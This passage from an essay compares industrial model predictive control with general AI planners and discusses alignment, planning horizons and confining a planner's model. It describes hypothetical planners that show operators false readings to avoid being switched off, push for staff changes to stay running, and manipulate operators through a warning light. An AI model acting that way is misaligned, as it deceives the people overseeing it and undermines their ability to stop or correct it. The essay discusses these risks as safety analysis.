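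Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem, meaning that nobody knows how to write costs that would make the agent pursue what people want. The agent can be dangerous even if every part works as designed. In the paper machine example, MPC over-dries the sheet at one point to lower the total cost, and an operator who distrusts the plan may switch the controller off. If the model also predicts the operator's reaction, and one of the controller's inputs affects the reading on the operator's screen, the lowest-cost plan is to over-dry the sheet and display a normal reading.

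This planner has an accurate model, a reasonable objective and a search that works. It deceives the operator because deception lowers the cost and the objective doesn't penalize it. An engineer could add a penalty for false readings, but the planner would then search for another way to keep the controller switched on, such as asking for a change of staff. Whatever its objective, an agent whose model includes the people who can stop it will often find plans that keep them from doing so.

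Learning the cost from human ratings does not remove the difficulty. A learned cost is another model, and the optimizer will favor plans that this model overrates, as the tank's controller did when it tripped the safety switch. An inventive planner also reaches situations unlike any that people rated, where the learned cost is least reliable. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might address his objections, though nobody had built the system.

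### How far ahead anyone can plan

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the world's unpredictability limits long-term planning. They accept that AI will surpass people at many skills but expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer. Their main example is weather forecasting, where sophisticated methods do much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but the gap closes further out because no method can predict much. They expect something similar for companies and countries, because these involve many people who are themselves hard to predict.

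A simple unstable plant shows how quickly skill runs out:

y(k+1) = 2·y(k) + u(k) + e(k)

Here e is a small random disturbance. With no control, any error in measuring y doubles at each step. A forecaster who measures y to within 0.01 will be wrong by 1 after about seven steps, even without disturbances. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by only about three steps.

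Barak and Edelman infer that an AI engineer will be more useful than an AI chief executive, and that people aided by AI tools with short-term goals could hold their own against an AI with long-term plans. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This suggests companies choose leaders partly for other qualities. It doesn't show how much an ability far outside the human range would help in the same job.

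The unstable plant also shows a gap in the inference. A controller that measures y at every step and sets u = −2·y keeps y about the size of a single disturbance for as long as it runs. It never needs to look more than one step ahead, even though nobody could forecast the uncontrolled plant ten steps ahead. MPC relies on the same kind of feedback when it replans. A planner that acts quickly can therefore steer a system over periods too long for it to have predicted, and can choose actions that make the future more predictable. The argument is stronger against an elaborate strategy fixed in advance than against an agent that keeps correcting its course. People with good short-term tools could correct their course too, so the example does not settle who would win.

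One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one area in which long, intricate plans are useful. Another pointed out that scientists also follow long programs, such as the one Hamilton conceived for proving the Poincaré conjecture and Perelman completed years later.

### Where the comparison with MPC breaks down

Engineers choose a list of inputs and outputs for each industrial MPC controller, but a model trained on a broad range of data has no such list. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats unknown dynamics as a system identification problem, as a control engineer would, but it also counts language models as implicit world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language world models intended for general agents. With such a model, engineers no longer have to learn about each new plant separately.

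This weakens the third step of the argument about planners, that the hard part is getting the model. MPC spread slowly because every plant needed its own test. A planner with a broad model might be competent in a field for which nobody deliberately built a model, and its designers might not know. The model would still limit what the planner could do, but the limit would be much harder to locate in advance.

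Plants also don't respond strategically. A valve sticks or wears, but unlike a person or company, it doesn't work out the controller's plan and change its behavior in response. The office building in Berkeley saved money by moving its heating and cooling away from expensive hours, while prices stayed as the researchers had set them. If most buildings in a city did the same, the cheap hours would become the busy ones, and the utility would have to change its prices. A test on one building could not reveal this, and the theorem excludes it by assuming fixed probabilities. Experience with MPC therefore leads us to overestimate how long a model stays valid once other planners are involved.

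A narrow model limits what a controller plans for, but the controller's actions still have effects outside the model. Suppose the heated tank stands in a closed room and has a gas burner that produces carbon monoxide. Because the controller has no variable for carbon monoxide, it will never plan to poison anyone, but it will also run the burner at full power whenever the tank is cold, even if someone is in the room. Industrial plants handle such hazards with alarms, ventilation and automatic shutdowns that work independently of the controller, so a narrow controller's good safety record may be largely due to this equipment.

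Finally, industrial controllers do not decide what to learn next. An engineer schedules the plant test and chooses its inputs. Even a dual controller, which chooses inputs partly to learn about the plant, only improves its estimates of the coefficients in a model whose form someone else chose. A more general agent could notice that its forecasts fail whenever a certain person is on shift, add that person to its model and run experiments on them.

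### Confining a planner by confining its model

If a planner cannot plan over what it does not model, people might make a powerful planner safe by giving it a model that covers only its task. MPC supports a limited version of this idea. A refinery controller cannot plan to mislead its operators, even with an optimizer a thousand times faster, because its model contains no operators.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rejects the idea for AGI. According to the essay, a system that can invent a new field of mathematics can also invent deception, and it could rebuild knowledge that engineers removed. This is a good objection to a system that makes its own models. It doesn't apply to a planner that can only use the model people supply, but such a planner is only as useful as that model. The disagreement is then about which jobs can be done with models that somebody else has built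 and checked. Running a refinery is one such job, but open-ended research probably isn't, because much of the work is deciding what to model.

Confinement also requires that the model hold all of the planner's knowledge. This was true of the quadratic programs in refineries, but the robot planners that start from demonstrations, or rely on a learned policy or value function, also have knowledge of their environment in those parts. An engineer who restricted only the world model would leave that knowledge unrestricted. Separating the parts in the software is not enough if training has spread the same knowledge across them.

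The data matter as much as the list of variables. Suppose one of a controller's inputs is a warning light, and during the plant test an operator shovels in more coal whenever it comes on. In the fitted model, switching on the light will warm the tank. A planner using this model will switch on the light to heat the tank, and so direct the operator even though the model has no variable for a person. To prevent this, engineers would need to know how people reacted during the test and keep those reactions out of the data, or at least recognize the resulting coefficient as suspicious. That is feasible for a tank model with two coefficients and much harder for a network trained on millions of recordings of human activity.

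The model must also stay confined. A controller that learns while running can absorb the operator's habits in the same way, so any updates would need limits on what they can represent. The planner would still need hard limits on its inputs and separate protection against the harms its model leaves out, because a narrow model doesn't prevent side effects.

Checking that a model is narrow is harder than building a planner that does well on narrow tasks. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test. Narrow goals therefore permit a narrow model but don't guarantee one, because an agent may have learned much more than its tasks require. Richens and colleagues' method for extracting a model can reveal what an agent must have learned, but they warn that it may underestimate this, for example when the agent has a good model but plans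 badly with it. Finding nothing about people in the extracted model would therefore be weak evidence that the agent has learned nothing about them.

Barak and Edelman suggest restricting powerful systems to short-term goals instead. The result on agents that seek only immediate outcomes gives this some support, since such agents need no model of longer sequences. But a short planning horizon does not make the goals short-term, because a terminal cost or a learned value function can represent everything beyond it. Anyone relying on a short horizon would have to examine these terms too.

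Restricting a model need not make a planner perform worse. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, studied robots that move blocks on a table, with a language model predicting the results of their actions. They limited the predictions to actions likely to work in the current state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. The planner had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than it did with a full model. They also proved that an agent able to carry out a limited set of instructions must contain a partial model that covers them. However, the restrictions must be accurate. When they gave the planner a perfect simulator but incorrect information about which actions were possible, it failed badly.

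Cost may decide how widely people use such restrictions. Building a separate model for every task brings back the expense that kept MPC out of most office buildings, while a broad model is already available. Refineries paid for narrow models because they had no alternative and the returns were large. A company that can buy a ready-to-use planner would need an incentive from a customer, an insurer or a regulator to choose a safer one that requires a plant test first.
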